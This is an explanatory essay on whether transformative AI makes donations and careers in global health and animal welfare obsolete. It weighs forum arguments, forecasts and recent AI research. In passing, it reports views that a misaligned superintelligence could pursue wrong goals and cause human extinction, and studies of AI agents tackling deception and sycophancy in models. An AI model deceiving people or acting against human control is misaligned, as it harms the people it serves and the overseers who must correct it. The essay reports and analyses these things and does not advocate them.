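# Does transformative AI make work on other causes obsolete?

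## What is the claim that AI will make other causes obsolete?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect it within a decade or two conclude that donations and careers devoted to global poverty, disease or the treatment of animals matter much less than they used to seem, because AI will either solve these problems or undo whatever the work achieves. The debate has taken place mostly within effective altruism, including on its online forum. Members of this movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good.

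In August 2022, a forum thread, *Are AGI timelines ignored in EA work on other cause areas?* (2022), put that question to people working outside AI. One reply came from an employee of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, who was speaking personally. This person wrote that AI would certainly affect net distribution once it arrived, but that until then the right thing was to keep helping as many people as possible. Nets wear out after about three years, so nearly all the good they do comes soon. The claim is harder to set aside for a campaigner trying to get hens out of cages, because companies can take years to carry out a cage-free pledge, and the campaigner now hears that AI will have ended factory farming by then.

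AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's working definition of superintelligence, which Fitch quotes in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance, usually taken to mean in nearly every field. Aligned AI reliably does what its designers or users intend, which may not be what is morally best. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. A cause is a problem area that people choose to work on, such as global health or animal welfare.

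### Strong and moderate forms

The strong form of the claim is that work on other causes is useless or nearly so, for now and perhaps permanently. The moderate form is that AI greatly reduces the expected value of that work (the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability). One forum commenter suggested a loss of perhaps 50 to 90 per cent, though this range illustrates the position and doesn't come from a model. The two forms need quite different evidence. A fair chance that AI arrives late, or that malaria persists after it arrives, is enough to refute the strong form. The moderate form could still be true in either case, and could still justify redirecting a lot of money. For example, if a campaign against factory farming keeps only 30 per cent of its value, a rival project that used to do half as much good is now the better choice, provided it keeps its own value.

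Even if AI halves a cause's cost-effectiveness, the cause falls behind a rival only if its lead was less than two to one. In the comments under Tobias Häberli's *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* (2025), one reader estimated that the Shrimp Welfare Project, which promotes the electrical stunning of farmed shrimp, had been about 64,300 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator of global health programmes. The reader assumed that the project brought stunning forward by ten years, and estimated that its cost-effectiveness would fall by half if the world were certain to end in ten years. Many people would reject the 64,300 figure because it depends heavily on how much a shrimp's pain counts, but the point about rankings doesn't depend on that figure.

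Proponents make three arguments. Aligned AI may solve the problems that other causes work on, so that nobody needs bed nets or cage-free campaigns. Misaligned AI may kill everyone, including the people and animals those causes are meant to help. Or AI may change economies, governments and technology so much that present plans stop working, in which case it would be better to save money and wait.

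### Undercut or outweighed

People in this debate often make two different complaints about a project together. One is that AI undercuts the project, meaning that it reduces the good the project does. The other is that the project is outweighed, meaning that it does as much good as before but something else would do more.

Suppose a malaria programme will prevent ten deaths a year for ten years, or 100 in all. If AI wipes out malaria at the end of the fourth year, the programme prevents only 40 deaths, because the other 60 would not have happened even without it. AI has undercut the programme by 60 per cent. Now suppose AI does nothing about malaria in those ten years, but the same money spent on making AI safer would prevent 300 deaths in expectation. The programme still prevents 100 deaths, but it is outweighed by the safety work. If AI wipes out malaria after four years and the safety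 work would also prevent 300 deaths, the comparison is 40 against 300. An undercut programme can still be the best option if the alternative would prevent only 20 deaths.

Some people who favour AI work regard undercutting as a side issue. They think other projects may be about as valuable as ever, but that AI is more important. That view is reasonable for a donor who could give to anything. It is less helpful to the many people who, as Häberli notes, believe AI will be transformative but don't work on it because they lack the personal fit, opportunity or right circumstances. They need to know whether the work they can do is still worth doing.

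### From the Singularity to "philosophy with a deadline"

The idea is older than effective altruism. It developed around the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which minds smarter than ours make progress so fast that we can't predict what comes next. On 18 November 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then seventeen and later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, announced an essay called "Staring Into The Singularity" to a mailing list of technological optimists. The announcement, *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), promised an explanation of why it is futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and an interim meaning of life, which was to reach the Singularity as fast as possible.

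Other members of the list thought this was cultish and would make people passive. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Singularity-worship* (1996), already took the "AI will solve it" route. It classed intelligence enhancement, nanotechnology and AI as "pre-Singularity" problems, which people should work on now. "Post-Singularity" problems, such as how to revive people frozen at death, could wait for smarter beings: "They'll solve it in seconds." Yudkowsky denied that this was an excuse for idleness, since somebody had to create the smarter beings.

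Yudkowsky included whether the new minds would be ethical among the questions to leave until after the Singularity, and answered it "of course". This early version of the claim therefore left out the possibility that AI destroys everyone. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), Yudkowsky admitted that large chunks of the 1996 essay were wrong, and called the dream behind it suspiciously malleable to the dreamer's own desires. *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) included the bad outcome as well as the good one. Yudkowsky allowed there that superintelligences might have no particular reason to be fond of humanity and might break us up for spare atoms. The same text mentions people who expect only a weak Singularity, in which very fast economic growth ends poverty and hunger, and suggests that they should divide their efforts in about the same way as people who expect something far stranger.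 Yudkowsky has since disowned the early writings, and in a remark quoted in *What does Eliezer Yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now* dismissed anything from before about 2003 as the work of a kid.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized a more optimistic version of the claim in *The Singularity Is Near*, which predicted the singularity for around 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, summarizes the promised world as one without poverty, disease or want. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). He agreed that ending disease and death would be wonderful, but argued that people still needed to deal with war, poverty, disease and climate change in the meantime. His argument rested partly on a guess that human-level AI was centuries or even millennia away, which now looks much less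 plausible. Yudkowsky objected in the comments at the time that not knowing how to build AI is different from knowing that it is far away, and that powered flight still looked fifty years off when it was five years off.

Aaronson had another reason that does not depend on when the Singularity arrives. If some clever people are already thinking about it, everyone else has less need to. The economist Robin Hanson, who took the prospect of advanced AI much more seriously, conceded in *Aaronson on Singularity* that its arrival need not fix despotism, death, poverty or ecological collapse. So even early on, people could expect advanced AI without expecting it to solve these problems.

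Bostrom gave a more careful argument for leaving work to others in *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline". He argued that a discovery makes information available sooner, so its value is the value of having that information earlier. This may be small, even when the information is important, if somebody else would soon have found it anyway. Bostrom therefore proposed leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors and working in the meantime to make such successors more likely.

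The argument concerns philosophy and mathematics, and it does not carry over easily to malaria. Bostrom makes an exception for solutions that people use immediately, and families can use a bed net the night it arrives. A cure that arrives in ten years cannot save a child who would die of malaria in two. The argument applies more strongly to slow research, since AI might produce in eight years a vaccine that would take a scientist fifteen.

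### The forum debates since 2022

Tristan Cook applied that difference between quick and slow work to donors' decisions in *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* (2022). Cook suggested that neartermists, who give priority to people alive now or soon, should count the later benefits of slow programmes for less, in line with the chance that AGI arrives first, and modelled how a funder would then divide its money. With shorter timelines (a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040), the model funder spent more on fast programmes. Cook endorsed the conclusions only weakly, and noted that some of the fast spending in the model was unrelated to AI and happened because the funder had used up the best slow options. This is a modest version of the moderate form of the claim, because it would only move money between programmes within global health.

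One reader of Cook's post thought it close to parody that a funder convinced of imminent AGI would rush money into quick welfare gains when it could be trying to influence the change itself. Another doubted that funders had thought the matter through, and guessed that many people keep AGI and global health in "separate magisteria", never considering the two together. The first objection has some force, but only against donors who think they can influence AI. Three years later, in a discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (2025), a commenter who had scolded Cook called the choice between proven health charities and hard-to-evaluate AI safety groups frustrating, and mentioned splitting donations half and half.

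In *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, a post about work meant to raise incomes, the forum user calebp applied similar reasoning to giving children pills against parasitic worms. The treatment is cheap, and much of the case for it is that the children may earn more as adults. If AI goes well and growth becomes extremely rapid, calebp argued, donors should be much less excited about a programme that slowly improves people's economic position. The argument assumes that the growth reaches the people who took the pills. A commenter on *The costs of caution* saw no reason to expect this, arguing that earlier gains in productivity have gone largely to people who were already comfortable, and that ending poverty takes a shift of power, which technology does not bring by itself.

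In January 2025, Häberli criticized the framing of this argument, saying that the community had split into people who worked on AI safety because they believed transformative AI was coming and people who worked on other things as if it were not. Häberli wanted everyone to assume that AI will probably reshape the world over the next 10 to 15 years, and to build that assumption into each project's theory of change, the steps by which the project is supposed to produce its benefit. Häberli argued that projects that are not robust to such a future are unlikely to be the best use of resources, but said explicitly that this did not mean everyone should move into AI safety.

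The test is sound for long projects but too strict for short ones, since work that produces results before AI transforms the world does not have to survive the change. One commenter reached the same conclusion and named animal welfare projects with results within five years as the best alternative to AI safety. Another thought that animal advocates should bet heavily on futures with transformative AI, because the default future without it looks so bleak for animals, but doubted that the same held for global health, where the trends are better. An animal advocate wanted colleagues to try to influence AI developers, since most of the world hardly cares about animal suffering and AI might make that indifference permanent. A first-year university student put the chance of AI that can do AI research by itself at 25 per cent by 2040 and asked what someone in their position should do about it in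 practice. The student was willing to give up a quarter of their impact by betting that such AI would arrive late. One reader challenged the premise, pointing out that financial markets were not pricing in an imminent transformation and that clever people have often made bold predictions that failed.

In May 2025 a forum contributor put the strong form of the claim bluntly, asking why anyone who believes that superintelligence is coming and will share human values should spend time and money on problems it will probably solve. The first reply was that even if AGI were certain to arrive in five years and end all disease, many children would die of malaria before then, and donations could reduce the number. The contributor agreed that malaria charities would be worth supporting if a good outcome were certain, but argued that nobody has that certainty, so the money should go to alignment. The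 contributor had moved from arguing that AI undercuts the reason to work on other causes to arguing that alignment outweighs them.

People do hold the strong view, though they seem to voice it more in conversation than in print. At an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area, people from projects outside AI expressed it about their own work, and some potential funders have doubted whether such projects are worth paying for. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced in March 2025 that it would concentrate more on AGI, but an adviser can do that because it thinks AGI matters more than other causes, without thinking they are obsolete. Some people who dispute the claim expect transformative AI to arrive late, while others expect it soon but doubt that it will bring down governments, change diets or share out wealth.

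## Does the argument hold up step by step?

Researchers who reject the argument have reconstructed it as three premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI transition, the period in which AI goes from one technology among many to the main force shaping the world, is a bottleneck. The value of the future passes through it, and other causes have no significant effect that goes around it.
2. If so, the only effective thing to do is to help the transition go well.
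3. Only direct work on AI, such as safety and alignment research, helps the transition go well.

It follows that only direct work on AI is effective. The critics who wrote this version admit that it is too strong and that "effective" is vague. The word could mean cost-effective, tractable, or just likely to make some difference. But anyone who holds that AI makes other causes pointless needs something like all three premises.

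The second premise has a gap. The first premise concerns the value of the future, meaning whatever happens during and after the transition, but a child whom a bed net saves from malaria this year benefits before then. To conclude that the net is ineffective, the argument must also assume that benefits before the transition are too small to count. Someone who expects trillions of future lives may well believe that, but then the net's benefits are outweighed by the value of those lives, and AI has not reduced them.

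Proponents defend the first premise by saying that after the transition, either AI will have solved our problems or everyone will be dead. This defence works only if those are the only two possible outcomes. Someone who gives a 10 per cent chance to extinction and a 50 per cent chance to a quick solution still has 40 per cent left for futures in which the old problems persist. Bertrand Russell's 1951 forecast about nuclear weapons allowed only for extinction, barbarism or world government by 2000, and none of these happened.

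The premise also treats the transition as a single event. That makes sense for people who expect an AI to improve itself rapidly until it is superintelligent. Others expect many separate changes, spread over years and reaching some countries and industries long before the rest. Research on how a poor country should build its clinics is probably wasted if AI transforms that country next year, but it could do a great deal of good if the change takes twenty years to arrive.

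### AI will solve it

The idea of leaving a problem to AI is most convincing for research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the AI-transition research group Forethought, uses the example of drug discovery. It argues that if AI soon makes it much faster to find promising compounds, people who search for them by hand make a difference only until that AI arrives, because it will then find far more than they do.

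But before a new compound can cure patients, somebody has to turn it into a reliable product, and health services have to deliver it. The critics therefore want proponents to explain how AI would remove obstacles that human intelligence hasn't. Shortages of energy, equipment or data can hold up a good idea for years, and so can the law. If aligned AI obeys human laws, and a law blocks the efficient solution, people will still have to campaign to change that law.

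Forethought accepts that some work can wait, but gives several cases where waiting fails. A problem may do its damage before any AI can deal with it. An opportunity may also close early. For example, countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last significant international agreement on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. Some work also takes years no matter how clever the people doing it are, because governments have to negotiate treaties and officials serve fixed terms. Forethought is mostly discussing problems that advanced AI would create, but malaria can also do its damage before AI is able to deal with it.

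Proponents can reply that the critics lack imagination, since a superintelligence might find solutions nobody has thought of or be persuasive enough to change a country's politics. This possibility is a reason to expect less from projects that would bring benefits in 2050, but it only weakly supports stopping work now. If the AI comes late, or serves somebody with other priorities, nobody will have done the work in the meantime.

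### Would AI solve AI safety as well?

If people should leave malaria to superintelligence because it will do everything better than they can, they should leave AI safety research to it too. Albert (2025) comes close to accepting this in the forum post *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?*, and wants AI to do much of the work on alignment because people are unlikely to solve it soon.

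Alignment, unlike ending malaria, has to come before superintelligence, because nobody can rely on a misaligned superintelligence to correct itself. AI could still end malaria in 2040 if nobody had ended it by 2035. But AI well short of superintelligence can already do some safety research, and according to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), using AI this way is the AI companies' main alignment strategy.

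In an April 2026 study, Anthropic had a weak AI model supervise the training of a stronger one, to mimic people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. Anthropic measured how far the training closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in seven days. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and raised this to 97 per cent. The Decoder reported that the gains did not carry over to Anthropic's production models.

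The results of a later experiment transferred better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on safety benchmarks. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had not trained against and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, did worse. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results.

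All ten failures were ones a benchmark can measure. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems because people may miss an automated researcher's mistakes when they have to judge the results themselves. frmsaul argues that people still have to decide which scores are worth raising, and that it is hard to devise a score for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, distinguishes between running experiments, conceptual work on what alignment should aim for, and making particular systems more aligned. Of these, running experiments suits present AI best.

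So AI undercuts some safety work just as it undercuts looking for new drugs by hand. A graduate student who plans to spend five years improving training methods against known benchmarks has more reason to worry about this than someone handing out bed nets. People usually answer that safety researchers should move to the parts of the field that AI does badly. That is good advice, but global health workers and animal advocates can do the same within their own fields.

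### AI will kill everyone

If AI has killed everyone by then, a campaign that would have helped hens in 2045 will help none. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about this for many years, think it will happen by default. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that superintelligent AI will very probably pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected result of building it with anything like today's methods is human extinction. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who has called 10 per cent a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction within 20 years and on another occasion put the risk above 50 per cent.

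These numbers matter because a project keeps its value if there is no catastrophe. Suppose a new law will spare a million hens after the dangerous period, provided no catastrophe happens. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the law spares 900,000 hens in expectation. With a 50 per cent chance it spares 500,000, and with a 95 per cent chance 50,000. Any hens it spares before the dangerous period are additional. So Hinton's lower figure reduces the law's expected benefit only slightly, and his higher one roughly halves it. The law becomes nearly worthless only if catastrophe is close to certain.

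Nuclear war is a useful comparison. Very little of what charities do today would matter after a global one either, but hardly anybody concludes that all other work should stop. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He put it at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. On those figures, the danger from AI reduces the expected value of other work by about a tenth, which is a hundred times the reduction from nuclear weapons but still leaves most of the value intact.

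AI also differs from nuclear war in that it may be more likely to kill everyone and is still under development, so working on it now is a little like working on nuclear weapons in 1943. These differences are good reasons to put more money into AI safety, and they show that it may matter more than other work, but they don't change the value of the hen law.

People who agree with Bensinger and colleagues can fairly answer that they put the risk far above 10 per cent, and at that level most long-term projects do lose most of their value. But Bensinger and colleagues also think that an aggressive enough policy response could prevent the catastrophe. The more likely someone thinks that response is, the more weight they should give to the futures in which it works, and those futures will still contain poor people and farmed animals. Some AI disasters would leave everyone alive but bring a permanent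 dictatorship or far more factory farming. Work that makes those outcomes less likely becomes more valuable as the danger grows.

### Waiting for the dust to settle

Even if AI brings neither rescue nor extinction, it might change prices, what governments are willing to consider and which problems are most urgent. A campaign designed today could then make no sense in ten years. On this view, it is better to invest the money, keep options open and start again after these changes have settled. That's sensible for some commitments. For example, a foundation that promises to spend thirty years on a single kind of farm reform is taking a large risk.

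As a general policy, the argument for waiting would justify delay at almost any time, because people nearly always know more later. The decision should depend on how much more they would learn by waiting and what they would lose in the meantime. Some knowledge will also stay useful. A new AI model won't change what makes chickens suffer, although breeders using AI might one day produce chickens that suffer differently. The critics add that someone who has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a cause can treat the possibilities as cancelling out and carry on. This works only if the person knows almost nothing about AI's likely effect, which is unusual. For instance, a charity that trains people for call-centre jobs can guess whether AI will help or hinder its work.

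A field that stops work loses mostly people. Money can sit in a fund and grow, but experienced staff find other jobs, and the officials who trusted them move on. After ten years there may be nobody who knows the subject well enough to direct AI systems or notice their mistakes. Proponents can answer that AI will have the expertise by then, and it may, but if people are still making the important decisions, much will depend on what they already know. Forethought warns that decision-makers may not learn fast enough once AI progress speeds up.

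Much AI work is also at risk of becoming obsolete. Future AI systems and the laws that govern them will differ from today's, so some current AI research and policy will be useless by the time it matters. Anyone who would pause animal advocacy because it may become obsolete needs to explain why AI governance work should continue.

### Could AI solve the problem alone?

The critics propose examining projects one at a time with a rough test. The first step is to count how many of four kinds of progress a project needs: knowledge (discovering something and making it work), culture, politics (including law) and economics. The more of these a project needs, and the more independent they are, the less likely it is that AI will be enough. If AI has a 70 per cent chance of achieving each of four independent kinds of progress, its chance of achieving all four is about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ×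 0.7).

The second step is to judge how good AI is likely to be at each kind of progress. The critics are most confident about knowledge, fairly confident about economics, and much less sure about culture and politics. The final step is to consider whether AI will also help the other side.

New malaria drugs do well on this test. They mainly require knowledge, and cheaper research and manufacturing would help with the economics. No industry profits from malaria, so hardly anyone will use AI to protect the parasite, although a malicious group could try to make it resistant to drugs. The weak point is politics, because AI might well invent a malaria drug with little human help and a government could still refuse to pay for it. After researchers developed highly effective treatments for HIV, political change in the United States took away money and infrastructure that had brought them to patients.

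Factory farming does badly on the test, because ending it probably takes all four. Even if AI found a way to make cultivated meat (grown from animal cells, without raising and killing an animal) very cheaply, companies would still have to build the plants, shoppers would have to want the product and governments would have to allow its sale. The meat industry will also have AI, and can use it to make farms more profitable and defend them in public. One of the people behind the test later conceded to a reader that building the plants might not take long in a much richer world, and based the argument on the social and legal barriers instead.

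The ratings are judgements, and the critics offered theirs only as an illustration. The one for knowledge already needs revising.

### What the mathematics results change

When the critics devised the test, they thought AI was best at problems with a huge number of possible answers and a clear measure of success, and weaker at problems that require insight. Since then, AI has become better than any person at solving open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of internal Claude models.

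Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined the 372 results that OpenAI released in early October after giving a model about 4,000 open problems. Only 21 per cent were counterexamples, which might come from the kind of search that computers have always been good at. Most of the rest proved or disproved something general, which such a search doesn't explain. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. On this evidence, AI should get a much higher rating for knowledge than it did when the critics devised the test.

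It is less clear how much this helps with malaria or factory farming. Solving a problem in mathematics takes little more than finding the answer. A computer can check the proof, and nobody has to take a drug, vote for a policy or fund a programme. djbinder also points out that a theorem stays proved. Malaria parasites, by contrast, evolve resistance to drugs, and governments can stop funding a treatment.

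Trials are slow because some effects take time to observe, and more intelligence doesn't change that. To find out whether a vaccine still protects children after three years, doctors have to wait three years. AI could save time by proposing better vaccines, so that fewer trials fail. It could also find early signs in the blood that predict later protection, but researchers would first have to show that those signs are reliable. Laws and consent are even less like mathematics, because the obstacle is often disagreement among people who may already understand the problem well.

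Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the results an achievement but questions whether they support predictions that AI will soon "solve physics" and cure cancer. Frank notes that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of human work on them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but has little patience with people who dwell on this, since progress in mathematics eventually leads to progress in science and technology. Frank and Aaronson can both be right, because the results are strong evidence that AI will speed up the thinking part of every problem but weak evidence about how long the rest will take.

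### When AI replaces the campaigners too

The test assumes that AI will mainly do research and that people will still largely handle culture and politics. One supporter of animal advocacy thinks this is a basic mistake, because AGI could also run campaigns, draft laws and work out strategy. On this view, it makes no sense to predict that AI will revolutionise food technology and that the farm lobby of 2026 will then block the result, since today's politics may not survive. The supporter thinks that either AI progress will slow down or the future will become very strange, and finds it implausible that AI will transform the world while factory farming carries on.

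A thought experiment from the same discussion illustrates the speed involved. If AI systems think and act a hundred times as fast as people, living alongside them might be like living through English history from 1520 to 2020 in five years. In the fourth year, railways would spread across the country, Darwin would publish *On the Origin of Species*, and the First World War would begin and end. Even if AI only reached the level of a very able person, nearly everyone might lose their job, and present political systems seem unlikely to survive that unchanged.

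This reply seriously weakens the test. The 24 per cent figure depended on the obstacles being independent. If a single general ability overcomes all of them, the chance of solving the whole problem rises back towards 70 per cent, and counting kinds of progress is much less informative.

The test is still useful because some obstacles are conflicts between groups. AI can supply good campaigners if animal charities are short of them, but if meat companies have brilliant AI campaigners too, the result may depend on which side has more money and what the public already wanted.

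Much also depends on whether people stay in control. If they do, laws and elections may last because people choose to keep them, and Forethought expects that new treaties and institutions could still take years to negotiate. If people lose control, the old obstacles to change disappear, and what happens to animals and poor people depends on what the AI values. This is one reason some advocates now try to influence those values.

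A supporter who makes this reply can still favor ordinary advocacy. If AGI is a long way off, or too unpredictable to plan for, campaigns for better conditions on farms remain a good choice. The reply is an objection to plans that assume AI will transform technology but leave lobbying and law as they are today. For example, training charity staff to use current AI tools may be worthwhile, but the training will become less valuable as the tools get easier to use, and worthless once AI can do the staff's jobs.

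### Does only direct AI work help?

The third premise fails if work in other fields also helps the transition go well, and some of it probably does. Systems that detect new diseases, and agreements that let countries respond to them together, could be useful in an emergency caused by AI. More speculatively, richer and more secure countries might find it easier to cooperate on AI.

The premise also assumes that direct AI work succeeds. If the transition is as unpredictable as proponents believe, it must be hard to know which present efforts will improve it. Some may do harm. People worried about AI risk helped found and fund companies that then sped up AI development. A reader of Albert's post doubted that their extra dollar or hour would affect AGI at all, whereas they could put either to good use in global health. Albert had no good answer for the average effective altruist, but thought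 moving into an AI policy career was one concrete way to help.

Defenders of AI work reasonably object that it would be surprising if the most important causes were the same whether or not the world is about to be transformed. They also point out that people who ask only whether their current job is still useful may never ask whether another would do much more good. One of them added that a project that looks excellent when people ignore AI will rarely look better once they take AI into account.

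The third premise has exceptions. Limiting who can buy the ingredients for biological weapons is only moderately useful while the main obstacle for most would-be attackers is not knowing how to make one. If AI gives them that knowledge, getting the ingredients becomes the main obstacle, and the same controls become more valuable. Proponents could save the premise by counting such controls, and any animal advocacy meant to influence AI, as AI work. The premise might then be true, but it would no longer be a reason to take money away from preventing pandemics or helping animals.

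## Would transformative AI end poverty and disease in the poorest countries?

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made the best-known case that AI could free poor countries from most disease and much of their poverty. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that such AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease by then.

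Amodei is less confident about progress in poor countries than about progress in laboratories. He guesses that "maybe 50%" of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries in those 5 to 10 years. His "dream scenario" for income is economic growth of 20 per cent a year across the developing world, half of it from AI helping governments make better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. For comparison, several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century.

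According to Amodei, annual growth of 20 per cent would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income per person in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of $2,000 per person, that rate leads to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so only the ten-year estimate comes close to China's current level of roughly $13,000. The region's population is also growing by more than 2 per cent a year, so income per person would rise more slowly than total output.

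He says the dream scenario won't happen by default, and that the health gains will take a huge effort in global health, philanthropy and political advocacy. His forecast, the best-known optimistic one, therefore assumes that people will keep doing this work.

Amodei has since put more weight on who gets the gains. In January 2026, he warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). According to Chiang's notes on his World Economic Forum appearance, *Read With Me*, he also worried about a "zeroth world" of roughly 10 million people, mainly in Silicon Valley, whose economy would grow by 50 per cent a year, cut off from everyone else's.

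In February Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that powerful AI would make growth come "very easily", but that distributing wealth and political freedom would stay hard. Patel asked what poor countries would do once labour was no longer scarce, since they usually catch up by combining underused labour with foreign capital and know-how. Amodei answered that philanthropy should play some role, but that he preferred growth from within those countries, and he suggested building data centres in Africa and AI-driven drug companies in developing countries. Data centres employ few people, though, so most households near one would gain only if their government taxed it and spent the money on them.

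The World Bank (2026) has made a similar claim about much simpler technology. It announced in August that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act quickly to improve power supplies, internet connections, skills and institutions. It mostly recommends "small AI", cheap programs that people can use by text message or voice call. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) lists present gains such as faster medical screening, better weather forecasts for farmers and help for teachers preparing lessons. These are useful but fall far short of a century of development, and the Bank warns that AI could widen the gap between countries if governments do nothing. The United Nations Development Programme expects a new era of rising inequality between countries.

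### From a discovery to a household

Intelligence helps most with discovery. For example, an AI could design a one-dose malaria vaccine for children in rural Malawi who keep catching the disease. Amodei points out that a very small number of researchers, often the same people repeatedly, make the most important discoveries in biology. These discoveries often come late. Scientists knew about CRISPR in bacteria for 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.

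Cheap AI may help even more with research that nobody will pay for now. According to Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), neglected tropical diseases account for about 12 per cent of the world's disease burden but less than 1 per cent of research spending. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Six takes on AI and global development* that breeding better crop varieties for poor countries usually costs more than it would earn, so cheaper research could make it worthwhile for the first time. Rethink Priorities, however, expects AI drug discovery to keep serving profitable markets unless governments or donors fund other work.

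Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need huge numbers of patients to detect any effect. Regulators approved the first COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks a very effective new drug could get through in about a year. A year is plausibly enough to show that a malaria vaccine works, but not how long its protection lasts.

A factory then has to make millions of doses at a price that Malawi or a donor will pay. AI can improve the manufacturing process, but somebody still has to build the plant and get permission from the patent owner.

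After that, the vaccine has to reach the village. AI could plan the routes and design products that need less delivery. A single dose is much easier to deliver than treatment every time a child falls ill. Amodei also mentions gene drives, genetic changes that spread by themselves through a wild population and could wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria. A gene drive would take one or a few central actions instead of millions of visits, but mosquitoes cross borders, so several governments might have to agree to it. Other medical problems are harder to solve centrally. A midwife with an AI-assisted ultrasound scanner can spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and a hospital with power, all close enough to reach in time.

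If the child gets the vaccine and stays well, the family is healthier but probably still poor. Advice from an AI might help the parents grow more maize, but they also need credit to buy fertiliser and a market for their crop. The mobile-money system M-Pesa lifted an estimated 194,000 Kenyan households out of poverty, about 2 per cent of all households in the country. Rethink Priorities reports much weaker evidence that mobile money raised productivity across whole economies.

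AI might create enormous wealth in California or Shenzhen, but a family in one of the poorest countries would get some of it only if someone bought their labour or crops, they owned part of a business, or a government or donor gave them money. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make any of these things happen.

AI may make people's search for a malaria vaccine less valuable, as it does the search for new drugs by hand. But the people who run vaccination campaigns would then have a better vaccine to deliver, so their work could become more valuable.

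### A treatment that works, and a government that stops paying

HIV shows how much can go wrong after a treatment is discovered. Drugs that suppress the virus have existed since the 1990s. Taken daily, they keep people alive for decades and stop them passing HIV on. Much of the money for treatment in Africa came from PEPFAR, an American government programme that began in 2003. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei credits programmes like this and private philanthropy with saving tens of millions of lives.

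In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and over the next few months it dismantled USAID, the agency that had delivered much of the HIV programme. The drugs still worked, but clinics lost staff and some patients lost access to them.

UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV, projected in 2025 that a permanent end to American HIV funding would cause about 4 million additional AIDS deaths by 2029. A broader projection in *The Lancet* that summer covered everything USAID paid for and came to about 14 million additional deaths by 2030, including 4.5 million children under five. Both assume that the money doesn't come back and nobody replaces it, so the real toll will be lower to the extent that some of the funding continued. But even a fraction of these deaths would be a very large loss from a problem that science had mostly solved.

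AI could reduce this kind of risk by inventing a cure. Someone would still have to pay for it, but only once, so cured patients wouldn't depend on next year's budget.

### Electricity, phones and computing power

About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa, roughly half the population, have no electricity. Some 13 per cent of the region's people have no mobile broadband coverage, and another 60 per cent have coverage but don't use it. One reason is that, for the poorest fifth, the cheapest device that can go online costs about 99 per cent of a month's income.

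Optimists reply that AI is spreading unusually fast, but its use is still uneven. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Those countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, though, so half of the traffic is less than their share, and they don't include the poorest countries. People in Singapore use Anthropic's model Claude about 4.6 times as much as the country's share of world population would predict. The figure for India is 0.27 and for Nigeria 0.2, so the average Singaporean uses Claude about 23 times as much as the average Nigerian.

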